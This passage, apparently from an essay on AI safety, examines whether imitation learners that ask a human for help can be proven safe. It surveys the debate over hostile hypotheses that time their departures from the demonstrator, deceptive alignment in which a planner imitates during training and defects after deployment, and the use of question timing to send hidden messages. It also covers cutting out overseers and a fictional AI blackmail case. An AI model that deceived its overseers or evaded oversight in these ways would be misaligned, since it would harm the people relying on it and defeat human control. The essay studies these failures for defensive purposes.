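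The proof assumes that the demonstrator never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking an optimal action. Under these conditions, the learner can approach optimal reward even if the demonstrator is usually mediocre. The learner's regret relative to the optimal policy shrinks as the fourth root of 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor and the planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions and a demonstrator who acts optimally at least 10% of the time, reducing the regret to 1% of the maximum takes a planning horizon of about 10²² steps, ignoring the constant.

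The first condition is a serious problem when the demonstrator is human. A clerk who leaks the database once in a billion days violates it. Worse, if every hypothesis allows for that rare leak, the algorithm classifies leaking as safe. It may then leak the database whenever doing so looks rewarding under its current hypothesis.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, protect against such actions with a pessimistic agent. From a countable list of world-models, the agent considers the most probable ones, up to a share β of the posterior weight, and picks the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one model of the demonstrator from its posterior and uses them to estimate the demonstrator's reward. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by a random margin,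 or if its own worst-case reward is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as the demonstrator and its query probability approaches zero, but they prove no rate for either result. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely ever to cause an event that has not happened before, provided that its models can compute whether the event has occurred.

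For each such event, the proof uses a "doom" model that matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, the doom model predicts exactly as well as the true model, so observations can't reduce its weight relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent takes the doom model into account and either avoids the event or defers.

The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the true world-model's prior weight and c is the doom model's weight relative to it. Suppose w = 0.01 and describing the event takes 100 extra bits, so that c is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Guaranteeing a probability of failure below 1% then requires 1 − β to be below about 10⁻³⁴. An agent this pessimistic also avoids harmless new actions that are as easy to describe as that event, such as replying about a new product, until the clerk has taken them first.

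The pessimistic agent is not an imitator, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a demonstrator who flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one with twice the reward of the other. In the long run, the agent chooses the higher-reward action more than half the time, so an observer will eventually become 99% certain that the choices are biased. This would probably never happen with the demonstrator in charge. The bias is welcome in this example, but limiting unprecedented events does not in general keep the agent's behaviour close to the demonstrator's.

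The table compares the methods, with constants and minor factors omitted.

| Method | Main assumptions | Questions | What the theorem bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian imitator | True policy on a countable list | Increasingly rare, possibly without end | Distance from the demonstrator, unlikely events |
| Nearest-query rule | Local generalization, exact distances, limited policy class | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Catastrophe regret and reward regret |
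| KWIK, finite class | Truth among the candidates, no noise | Number of candidates − 1 | Wrong answers (none) |
| RAIL | Simulator, deterministic demonstrator | H log(H³/ε) in favourable cases | Average regret after training |
| Selective sampling | Known model class, few close decisions | Proportional to the eluder dimension | Number of excess errors |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Finitely many hypotheses and states, demonstrator never enters traps | (1 − γ)^(−1/4) | Regret relative to the optimal policy |
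| Pessimistic agent | True world and demonstrator on countable lists | Probability approaches zero, no rate | Unprecedented events |

### Disagreement between trained networks

None of these algorithms is practical for a large neural network. Roboticists commonly use an ensemble of networks instead, each trained from a different random starting point or on a different subset of the demonstrations. The robot asks a person for help when the networks output clearly different actions.

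Some experiments support this idea, including the simulated spacecraft landings by Goel and colleagues. But the threshold for asking can be hard to set. Judah and colleagues tested a related method, which pauses and asks when the learner's uncertainty is too high. Its automatic procedure for choosing the threshold did not always work well, because it was sensitive to the initial training data. Sekhari and colleagues note that earlier attempts to make DAgger ask fewer questions came with no guarantee on how many it would ask.

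When all the remaining candidates in KWIK agree, their answer must be right, because the truth is one of them. An ensemble contains only a few of the many policies that fit the data, and almost certainly not the demonstrator's. Suppose 99% of the policies that fit the archive would send the client database to a stranger, and the clerk's is among the 1% that would refuse. There is a 95% chance that five networks drawn at random from these policies would all send it, so the robot usually doesn't ask. Reducing the chance of such a miss to one in a million would take about 1,400 independent draws, and real networks trained on the same data are not independent.

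Disagreement is also less informative in an ensemble than in KWIK. Each question in KWIK permanently eliminates at least one candidate, so the questions eventually stop. Retraining an ensemble after a question produces new networks that may disagree about something else, without reducing any count of remaining candidates. The networks may also disagree about which of two equally good greetings to use, and so ask for help unnecessarily.

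SeqRejectron shows one way to give disagreement between a few policies a precise meaning, but it has to search all the policies that fit the archive for suitable validators. Simply training five networks skips this search, so they may not differ in the right places.

Developers also have a reason to prefer ensembles that rarely ask for help, because each question takes up someone's time. In a survey of robot learning in *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn that although fewer interventions may reduce costs, withholding necessary help can undermine safety. A falling number of questions can mean either that the robot has learned the task or that its networks have come to share the same mistakes.

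## Could a hostile hypothesis inside the imitator defeat the guarantee?

Networks trained on the same data usually share mistakes by accident, whereas a hostile hypothesis predicts the clerk's actions well and then deliberately gets one wrong, for example when a stranger asks for the client database.

Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) explains why a learner might find a hostile model. A rich set of models includes some that pursue their own goals, even if only a tiny share do. A powerful search keeps only the best predictors, and some of the hostile models will predict very well. Researchers call the broader risk that training produces a model with unintended goals the inner alignment problem.

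A low average error gives little protection. A Bayesian average's total log loss exceeds that of the clerk's true policy by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the prior weight of the truth. With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound is 1,000 bits, so the average could still give the clerk's only possible reply a probability of one in a thousand on a hundred occasions. One such occasion could be enough to leak the database. A comment below *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) likewise points out that hostile models can stay well within such bounds while timing their errors carefully.

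### Asking when the models disagree

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen argued that the Bayesian imitator limits what a hostile hypothesis can do. If the clerk's true policy is in the top set and would never send the database, a hostile hypothesis that predicts "send" can only make the imitator ask the clerk. The clerk's refusal then counts against that hypothesis.

The questions can therefore be rare and still come in time. A hostile hypothesis that matches the truth for ten years causes no questions during those years, then causes one on the day it first differs from the truth.

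The defence fails if the demonstrator's true policy is outside the top set. Koen Holtman, a commenter on the post, imagined ten billion equally plausible policies and an α so large that only 10,000 of them fit in the top set. If those 10,000 are all hostile and depart from the demonstrator's policy together, an imitator acting on them can kill the demonstrator. Its later questions then get no response, which it treats as evidence that the demonstrator's policy is to do nothing. It eventually matches that policy, as the convergence theorem guarantees. Holtman agreed that an α below one in ten billion prevents this.

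### A different dissenter each time

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Cohen with a case that requires a huge number of questions. Suppose there are 1,000 equally plausible hypotheses about a deterministic clerk, one true and 999 hostile, and 1,000 decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On every decision, 999 hypotheses predict the same action and one predicts a different action, and each hypothesis is the exception exactly once. On one decision, therefore, only the true hypothesis predicts the clerk's actual choice, and the 999 hostile ones all predict the catastrophic action.

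The imitator cannot identify the critical decision in advance, so it has to keep asking the clerk. Each answer before that decision eliminates only one hostile hypothesis, and the answer on the decision itself eliminates all those that remain. If the critical decision is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence, the imitator asks about 500 questions on average and 999 at most. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining hypotheses, ten questions would be enough. The number of questions here grows as 1/w, instead of the log(1/w) that halving would give.

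Christiano thought w was probably below 2^(-100 trillion) for a human demonstrator, which would make any bound proportional to 1/w useless. Cohen agreed that his algorithm could do no better in this case and that his proven bound was worse. But he considered the case unrealistic for the early phase, when ordinary text should eliminate most wrong models. He argued that the number of questions after that would depend on the true model's weight relative to that of the hostile models.

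### Kosoy's sketch

Vanessa Kosoy turned this comparison into an algorithm for the case where hypotheses are deterministic and there are two possible replies. Let ε be an upper bound on the combined prior weight of all hostile hypotheses, and δ a lower bound on the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

1. Discard every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ.
2. For each e-mail, add up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict each reply.
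3. If one reply leads by more than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts the other reply, send it.
4. Otherwise ask the clerk, and discard the hypotheses that were wrong.

Hostile hypotheses cannot create a lead of more than ε, so the same reply would be ahead without them.

At first, the imitator asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the remaining weight. After roughly log₂(1/ε) questions, the remaining weight is close to ε. Each further question removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, so only about ε/δ further questions are possible. The total number of questions is therefore about log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

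With ε = 1% and δ = one in a million, the bound is about 7 plus 10,000 questions. A bound of 1/δ would be a million. The table gives more examples, ignoring constants.

| Hostile weight ε | Weight of the truth δ | Questions that halve the weight | Later questions, ε/δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 7 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 17 | 10 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰ | 1,000 | 10³⁰ |

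A tiny δ is affordable as long as ε is not much larger.

In Christiano's case, ε is 0.999, so Kosoy's imitator also asks every time. If only nine of the 1,000 hypotheses were hostile, ε would be 0.009, and a single hypothesis that disagreed with the rest would no longer trigger a question. The imitator would then follow the majority even if that one hypothesis was true. Kosoy accepts this on the assumption that any predictor built only from non-hostile hypotheses is safe. A non-hostile hypothesis can be wrong, but its errors are not selected to cause harm. Kosoy had noted earlier that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis, and so wanted a formal justification for the assumption.

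Christiano agreed that the sketch settles the number of questions for deterministic demonstrators. For demonstrators who vary their replies, he expected something like (ε/δ)², which would be 100 million questions in the first example, because a hostile hypothesis could then shift probabilities slightly instead of openly departing from the demonstrator's replies.

### Is the hostile model shorter than the true one?

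Under a prior that favours short programs, each extra bit halves a model's weight. Christiano gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If a model of the clerk takes a trillion bits, a hostile model needs to be only 100 bits shorter, or one part in ten billion, to have 2¹⁰⁰ times its weight.

Cohen's best guess was that the hostile model is longer, because it has to compute both what the clerk would really do and when and how to depart from that. Removing the second computation leaves an honest model that should be shorter.

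Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole. A self-extracting file is shorter than the program it unpacks and runs. Similarly, a hostile model could begin with a short description of a reasoner that works out a good model of the clerk. An honest model might be able to use the same reasoning without the hostile goal, but Christiano thought proving this was the hard part. If an honest model could always do this, the learner wouldn't need to ask and could use the simplest model that fits. Cohen said he mainly expected this to be true, and worked on inner alignment in case he was wrong.

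*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls it "exactly wrong" to claim that hostile models must be more complex, because nobody knows how to prove it. A model of a world full of people already has to describe goals and planning, so a hostile model may get both without added complexity. It may also be possible to turn any honest model into a hostile one by inserting a short piece of code. If the code takes 20 bits, the hostile version has about a millionth of the honest version's weight. One such version would add little to ε/δ, but its existence would mean that no prior could effectively exclude hostile models.

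Nobody in the debate could calculate ε/δ, and guesses ranged from below 1 to above 10³⁰. So Kosoy's formula identifies the quantity that matters but doesn't show that the number of questions would be practical.

### Would the attacks be spread out?

The count of ε/δ assumes that each hostile hypothesis departs from the truth on a different e-mail. Cohen doubted this, because some moments are much better for an attack than others, so many hypotheses should choose the same ones. A single question exposes every hypothesis that departs at the same time, however much weight they have. A hypothesis that attacked at a worse moment would help exhaust the clerk's patience, but only the other hypotheses would benefit.

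Christiano answered that a popular moment is a bad time to attack if the imitator is almost certain to ask a question then. Suppose the company will answer only a billion questions, and there are two billion competent hostile hypotheses. At some of the two billion best opportunities, the chance of a question must be at most one half. The company should then expect at least half the damage that an attack at the two-billionth-best opportunity would do. Cohen objected that the imitator does not allocate its questions beforehand. It asks whenever a hypothesis in the top set departs, so each attack triggers its own question, and an attack can succeed only if the company loses patience and raises α.

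Other commenters suggested that hostile hypotheses might cooperate, or might prefer another's victory to a shutdown. Cohen replied that the hypotheses never interact, and that any of them would do better by letting the others make the sacrifice. His reply is plausible, but it is a guess about the strategies of minds nobody has observed, and that is a weak reason to replace the worst-case count with a smaller one.

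### Questions as a weapon

Kosoy's sketch also assumes that asking never makes safe behaviour unsafe. Demski considers this the approach's most serious weakness, because hostile hypotheses can control when the imitator asks. They could make a self-driving car request help during an emergency manoeuvre, or use the timing of questions to send messages to the outside world. The Bayesian imitator's theorems about unlikely events exclude such effects by assuming fairness, so they give no protection if asking changes what happens.

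A hostile hypothesis can also cause many questions while losing little weight with each answer. Suppose the clerk grants half of all borderline refunds, and a hostile hypothesis with the same weight as the truth predicts that the clerk grants 60%. If these are the only two models in the top set, the imitator asks the clerk about 10% of these requests. Each answer reduces the hypothesis's weight relative to the truth by only about 2% on average, so the hypothesis can cause about 340 questions before its relative weight falls to one thousandth.

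The company also cannot keep the imitator in a safe test environment until all the disagreements have appeared, because two programs can agree for an extremely long time before they differ. The longest possible delay grows faster with program length than any computable function, so the company might have to answer a question at any point in the future.

Kosoy pointed out a different gap, which is that a hostile hypothesis might attack through the physical side effects of the computation, for example by exploiting a hardware fault, without ever making a wrong prediction. The best defence Kosoy knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

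### Gradient descent and Bayesian updating

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which starts with one set of parameters and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss, rather than by keeping a ranked list of models. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian.

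Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this misread the proposal. He said the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which chooses among models of the demonstrator, and those models can still be hostile. He still agreed with Hubinger that the work mostly does not address what makes inner alignment hard in practice. Kosoy called the objection "completely unfair", arguing that the problem exists even for perfect Bayesians and that the lack of a good mathematical theory of deep learning is a separate difficulty.

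Hubinger accepted the correction and marked the original comment as one he no longer endorsed. He still thought most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. A local search finds whichever good model is easiest to reach, so the result depends on that one model being honest. Repeating the search from different starting points may not help much, because the resulting models tend to behave alike.

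Kosoy expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian reasoning, and proposed training a network to decide when to ask. The network would practise on a vast number of artificial environments drawn from a simplicity prior. It would receive a reward for accurate predictions, a penalty for bad ones and zero for asking. If the real world is a typical draw from the same prior, a hostile model cannot distinguish practice from deployment. Practising in n environments, each for as long as the deployment will last, should therefore reduce the probability of failure to about 1/n. Hubinger doubted that such a system could be useful without access to real text, which would reveal that it had left the artificial environments.

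Cohen claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning. His result therefore supports the principle of asking for help when models disagree, but it doesn't establish anything definite about a network that has only one model.

### The case that imitation is safe anyway

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction, even if it never asked for help. The debate so far has instead assumed that a learner needs protection against hostile hypotheses. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans extremely poorly, which an advanced imitator should not do. They conclude that any argument otherwise needs to be very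 rigorous.

Critics of a 2024 version of the argument disputed its appeal to history. In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter, Matthew Barnett accepted the conclusion but argued that people have failed to take total control because they lacked the ability, not the desire. There is no evidence of what a person with that ability would do. He thought imitators were probably safe for a different reason, which was that they would not be powerful enough. Vasco Grilo replied that people lose interest in taking risks for more wealth once they have enough, and that a good imitator would share this trait. Geoffrey Miller objected that some extremists do want mass death and could be the ones imitated. Grilo thought such groups would be unable to afford the leading models.

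A bad imitation may also become obvious only after the disaster, because an imitator that has matched its demonstrator for ten years can still depart from it once. The simple argument therefore depends on whether a learner is likely to contain something that waits for the right moment. Most of the six opposing arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer are arguments that this is likely.

### A simulated civilization

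They call one of these the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might be producing all of his observations. It comes from a 2016 essay by Christiano about the universal prior, which includes every computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs simulate simple universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might guess that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions, and make their universe output the same data that this person has observed. The program simulating them would then count as a good model of, say, the clerk. The beings could then output a false prediction at a critical moment to serve their own interests.

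In the discussion below Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), Christiano described how such beings might proceed. They discover that their physics is a very simple program and suspect they exist inside someone's calculation. They devote a tiny share of their resources to influencing it, perhaps by arranging star-sized clumps of matter into a message, and never find out whether this worked. Even if just 1% of such civilizations try, this adds only about 7 bits to the description.

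Cohen objected that the beings cannot know which features of their universe determine its output. If the output depends on 80 instructions, each with three equally likely forms, there are about 10³⁸ possibilities, and the beings cannot work out the right one however intelligent they are. Christiano replied that an honest model has a similar problem because it must specify one particular camera on Earth as the source of its data. A civilization can try many channels at once and make its message much easier to locate than an ordinary camera.

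The beings have to choose which data to reproduce, and Christiano suggests they sample from important worlds that they could exploit. The 2025 paper also objects that a program could sample from the same worlds directly, without simulating any beings. Cohen and Hutter consider this program much simpler, and it contains nobody who would insert a false prediction. Both programs need the same amount of information to specify a location within the world. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with the beings were simpler, we should believe that something like a demon had supplied our own lifetime of observations.

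This objection is strongest if "an important world" is easy to define directly, but it may not be. A few simple laws of physics can give rise to beings who recognise important decisions, while a direct definition of importance might take many more bits. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives another reason for doubt. The universal prior contains no assumption that its data come from a machine somebody built, so an honest model needs extra bits to specify this. A hypothesis about beings who care only about influencing decision-makers already implies much of this information, so it needs fewer extra bits.

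The same essay lists demanding conditions for the attack, including a simple universe where intelligent life evolves early, has vast computing power and wants to influence other universes. It suggests that the universal prior is probably harmless in practice. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, so beings inside a program could neither use it nor simulate someone who does. Any real learner would use an approximation, and it is unclear whether the attack would work on one. The argument therefore matters most for an imitator whose list contains all programs. It does not apply to one like the simulated travel agency, because none of its half a million models contains a civilization.

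### A planner inside the network

The Deceptive Alignment Argument, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, does not involve another universe. Suppose training produces a network that contains a planner with its own goal. The planner infers that a bad prediction would cause training to change its parameters, so it lets the network imitate the clerk during training and pursues its own goal after deployment.

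Cohen and Hutter first question how the planner would come to believe this. It exists only because it helps the network predict, which requires understanding only the current computation, from input to prediction. It has never observed its choices affecting anything outside the network. Its job doesn't require the additional theory that it runs on a computer on Earth and will still be "itself" after its parameters change.

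They also argue that the planner could not protect itself. Some part of the network has to predict what the clerk would do. During training, the planner helps only by approving that prediction every time, which a constant "yes" would do just as well. The planner's parameters would reduce the loss more if they did something else, such as recognising exceptions, so training should gradually repurpose them. The planner can only approve or refuse, which gives it far too little control to prevent changes to a large number of parameters.

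The same pressure applies if the planner and the imitating part share parameters. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If it then trains only on pictures, it will get worse at identifying artists.

They stress that this is not a "knockdown argument", partly because it depends on the network's architecture. There are reasons to doubt both steps. According to *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a model that predicts text about the whole world may already need to represent things like its own training process, so the planner's beliefs could add little to what it already represents. Cohen and Hutter would answer that knowing about computers on Earth is different from connecting one's own choices to one of those computers.

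As for the second step, a switch that is always on passes hardly any training signal to the planner that operates it. If the planner still outputs "yes" after small changes to its parameters, those changes do not affect the loss, so the gradient is close to zero even if the planner does nothing to keep it there. Training might then repurpose those parameters too slowly to matter. Only experiments could show how quickly this repurposing happens in real networks.

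### The remaining four arguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Attention Director Argument (2008) is that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that whatever makes this choice has the goal of predicting accurately and might seize the world's resources to do it better. Cohen and Hutter reply, much as they do for the deceptive planner, that the simplest account of what the attention director's choices affect goes no further than the current computation, so it has no reason to consider actions in the outside world.

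In 2019, David Krueger suggested that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler description of human behaviour than "achieve X as a human would". An imitator that adopted the first description might take control of the world to ensure X. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever behaved like this, so a good learner can easily distinguish the two descriptions. They also think it would be cumbersome for a learner to model people as optimal in a few contexts and as human everywhere else.

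In Gwern Branwen's version, from a 2022 story, a text model concludes that it is writing the part of a superintelligence that takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless somebody deliberately sets up such a story. Even then, the model would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a plan that works. This is reassuring about world conquest, but it doesn't rule out lesser harms that a human author could easily devise, such as Claude's blackmail in the fictional company.

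Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a program able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan, which it could then use to take control. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning subroutine only outputs a plan for the problem it receives. For example, it might compute which e-mails a simulated clerk should send to buy computers, but that computation does not send the e-mails or buy anything.

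These answers concern systems that only imitate, whereas Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents. Cohen and Hutter regard reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term as a serious extinction risk, and want regulators to restrict them more than imitators. Their safety argument therefore covers a purely predictive base model, but not the agent that developers train from it.

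## What would a guarantee for a superintelligent imitator have to establish?

A superintelligent imitator would learn from people but outperform them at most tasks. It could do so by running as millions of fast copies, by combining the work of many imitated people, or through further training after the imitation. Cohen and Hutter think it needs no mathematical guarantee as long as the imitation is faithful, because no human has ever done anything like wiping out humanity. This may well be right about extinction, but it is less reassuring about lesser disasters, which people do sometimes cause. Somebody also still has to establish that the imitation is faithful.

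Testing cannot establish this at a large scale. Suppose a million copies of the company's imitator each make 10,000 decisions a day, or about 3.7 trillion a year in total. If the company accepts a 1% chance per year that some copy causes a catastrophe, each decision can have at most about a 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ chance of causing one. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take 300 years of operation without a catastrophe. A proof could replace that test only if it met eight requirements.

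### 1. It must hold when no candidate matches the demonstrator exactly

The Bayesian imitator's theorems assume that the clerk's exact policy is on the list of models, and most of the log-loss bounds assume that it is among the candidates, but no network represents a person exactly. The mismatch is likely to grow as a system takes on more tasks, since a class of policies that captures how a clerk handles refunds may not capture how a research team designs a vaccine.

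Without realizability, training with log loss can lose a factor of order H. Rohatgi and colleagues mention two partial remedies. The factor disappears if some candidate is close to the demonstrator in χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative differences between two sets of probabilities. This condition is strict, because χ² divergence can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is small. For a simple kind of two-token language model, extra computation can reduce the factor by any chosen constant.

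The Bayesian imitator might not need an exact match. If one model in its top set never gives a reply a probability more than 1% above the clerk's, the minimum rule holds the imitator to the same limit when it acts by itself. But there is no proof yet that such a model would stay in the top set, because the existing proof tracks the weight of the true policy. Kosoy hopes to solve the problem with "infra-Bayesian" hypotheses, which describe only the parts of the world that the learner has the computing power to model. In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy said the right prior for this was still far off.

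### 2. Its numbers must be informative at realistic prior weights

The Bayesian imitator's bounds rule out almost nothing even if the clerk's policy starts with a weight w of 1%, and capable systems need larger model classes, which will make w smaller. A usable bound would have to grow only as ln(1/w), as the total error of an exact Bayesian average does, or depend only on the weight of hostile hypotheses relative to that of the clerk's policy.

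A logarithmic bound for the exact average might not hold in practice, because real systems only approximate that average. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) measure the approximation's quality by its extra log loss η, averaged over the prior. For a clerk whose policy has prior weight w, they prove that the approximation can add a total squared error of up to order η/w, and that this bound can't be improved in general.

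Suppose a series of opening replies has a probability of one in a million under the Bayesian average, but one particular clerk always begins that way. An approximate predictor could match the average everywhere else and predict the next replies by coin flip after that opening. Each coin flip adds at most one bit of log loss, and only in one case in a million, so an average extra loss of 0.01 bits allows 10,000 coin flips in a row. Because this clerk always begins with that opening, the clerk's imitator would make all 10,000.

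Averaged over clerks drawn from the prior, the added error is only of order η. Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why models do well on benchmarks and badly in rare environments. For cases in between, where no type of clerk is more than C times as common in deployment as in the prior, their bound is of order log C + Cη. With C = 1,000 and η = 0.01, this is about 20, compared with 10,000 for the unlucky clerk. A company could therefore get a useful bound by showing that its demonstrators are not too unusual under the prior, or by adding training data for those who are.

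### 3. A network's uncertainty must mean what the proof needs

The proofs rely on posterior weights for every model on the list, but gradient descent produces a single network. Christiano expects efficient learners in general to run one model most of the time. If a safe imitator has to run every model that could matter, the compute it needs could grow in proportion to the ratio of the weight on hostile models to the weight on the true one.

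Kosoy suggested several ways to find disagreement among neural networks. One is to train, for each prediction, a second network that gives the opposite answer, then compare how quickly the two networks learned or how large their weights became. Suppose the imitator would refuse a stranger's request for the client database. If a network that sends the database fits the archive almost as easily, the archive doesn't determine the right answer and the imitator should ask. Rejectron uses the same principle when it searches for a candidate that disagrees. But Kosoy presented this method as speculation, and it needs a training run for every decision, or ten billion a day across the million copies.

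The theorem only has to limit one kind of approximation error, in which the approximation overlooks a sceptical model that belongs in the top set and the imitator acts when it should have asked. An approximation that makes the imitator ask too often is merely inefficient. A proof would therefore have to show that some practical procedure nearly always finds the most sceptical model that still fits the evidence well.

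### 4. It must protect rare, high-stakes decisions

An imitator that makes ten billion decisions a day will face a one-in-a-billion situation about ten times daily. Guarantees that average over the training data allow almost any behaviour in such situations. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows this for a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent. If the model's total KL divergence over an episode is at most η, its error after an opening that has probability p in training can be as large as η/p. With η = 0.001 bits and an opening that occurs once in a million training episodes, the bound is 1,000 bits, which is enough for the model to be wrong about everything that follows.

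Two kinds of rarity can also multiply. Suppose one client in 10,000 is a hospital, and the archive contains an offer of emergency credit in one negotiation out of 1,000. If a system makes this offer to every hospital, its error in predicting their responses can be up to ten million times its training error. The full factor applies only if the correspondence already shows that the client is a hospital. If hospitals look like any other client until they respond to the offer, the factor for that response is only 1,000.

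The Bayesian imitator's guarantee already has the right form, because it caps the probability of each action at the clerk's own, however rare the situation is. Meeting this requirement would mean keeping that cap under weaker assumptions.

### 5. The demonstrator and the environment must not react to the imitator

Cohen and colleagues' bounds on unlikely events depend on fairness, an assumption that becomes less plausible as a system grows more capable and more widely used. Clients will learn to recognise a program that writes much of the world's business mail, and some will look for ways to exploit it. The clerk is also vulnerable, because someone who answers hundreds of questions a day will often know a situation only through the imitator's description of it.

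An approximate version of fairness might be enough. Suppose every response is at most 0.1% more likely after an e-mail from the imitator than after the same e-mail from the clerk. Each step then multiplies the probability of a correspondence by an extra factor of at most 1.001, which compounds to at most about 2.7 over 1,000 steps. With a limit of 1%, the bound over 1,000 steps is about 21,000. Extending the proof this way is easy, but showing that people stay within such a limit when they deal with a system that understands them very well would be much harder.

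The limit would also have to rule out deliberate interference. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano observes that a flexible system would have many opportunities to cut out its overseer. Oversight therefore works only if the system cannot do this or, more realistically, has no motive to.

### 6. Asking for help must itself be safe

The theorems about deferral assume that the demonstrator answers before the next decision and that waiting does no harm. This is realistic for a single program that answers e-mail. But if a million copies ask about one decision in 10,000, the people behind them receive

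1,000,000 × 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000,000

questions a day. At two minutes per question, answering them takes about 4,200 people working eight-hour days. In the two minutes that a clerk spends on one question, the copies make about 14 million further decisions.

The same situations are unfamiliar to every copy of a model, so the copies' questions tend to arrive together. If the questions were independent, about 42,000 would arrive each hour, give or take a thousand, and the staff could plan for them. But if a new law raises the query rate to 1% for an hour, 4.2 million questions arrive, which is more than four days' work. A single ruling might settle thousands of similar questions, if someone can tell which ones are similar.

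Something like this happened in San Francisco during a power cut on 20 December 2025. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got past more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

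Some of the stopped cars blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote assistance treats each car independently. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

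Christiano listed this kind of correlated failure, in which all the aligned systems block at once, among the main open problems for imitators that ask for help. Kosoy replied that people could start with a single AI project that researches how to organise the world, instead of overseeing trillions of robots. This would greatly reduce the number of questions, but a mistake in answering one could matter far more.

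*Human in counterfactual loop* describes a way to avoid waiting altogether. The system consults a person about a random 0.001% of its decisions, and otherwise does what it predicts the person would say. For the million copies, this means 100,000 consultations a day, none of them urgent. But a decision that could end in disaster has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching a person. The system relies on its predictions even in unfamiliar situations, where the Bayesian imitator would defer to a person.

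A theorem that met this requirement would have to limit the total number of questions all copies ask in any hour. It would also need a default action that stays safe for as long as an answer might take. Competition will probably make long waits harder to accept. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that as AI systems become more capable, not leaving decisions to them becomes increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible.

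### 7. The demonstrator's judgement must be sound in new situations

The imitator asks the clerk when its models disagree about what the clerk would do, whether or not the clerk is likely to be wrong. This hardly matters for refunds, but a superintelligent system will often face decisions that are new to people too, such as whether to approve a drug that another AI has designed by a method nobody understands.

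Suppose people answer such questions correctly 60% of the time. If all of the million daily questions are like this, people answer 400,000 of them incorrectly each day. The wrong answers also become training data, so the convergence theorem guarantees that the imitator learns to make the same mistakes without asking.

The problem is especially serious when judging whether an AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers plans to hand alignment research over to AI agents once they outperform people at it. The paper argues that the end product of this research, an overall assessment of a system's safety, could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. A faithful imitation of human researchers would not prevent this if the researchers cannot recognise the errors themselves.

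A guarantee could rest on weaker assumptions about the demonstrator. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) designs an agent whose human or AI mentors need to know a safe action but need not recognise every dangerous one. For example, a person who does not understand a new drug can still decline to approve it.

The imitator could also learn from better judgement. Because answers in Christiano's scheme are not urgent, a person could spend far longer on each one, or a large group could decide together, and the imitator would learn to predict the result. The guarantee would then be as good as that deliberation. Only experiments with people can show whether weeks of thought make them reliable on entirely new questions.

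### 8. It must cover systems that exceed their demonstrator

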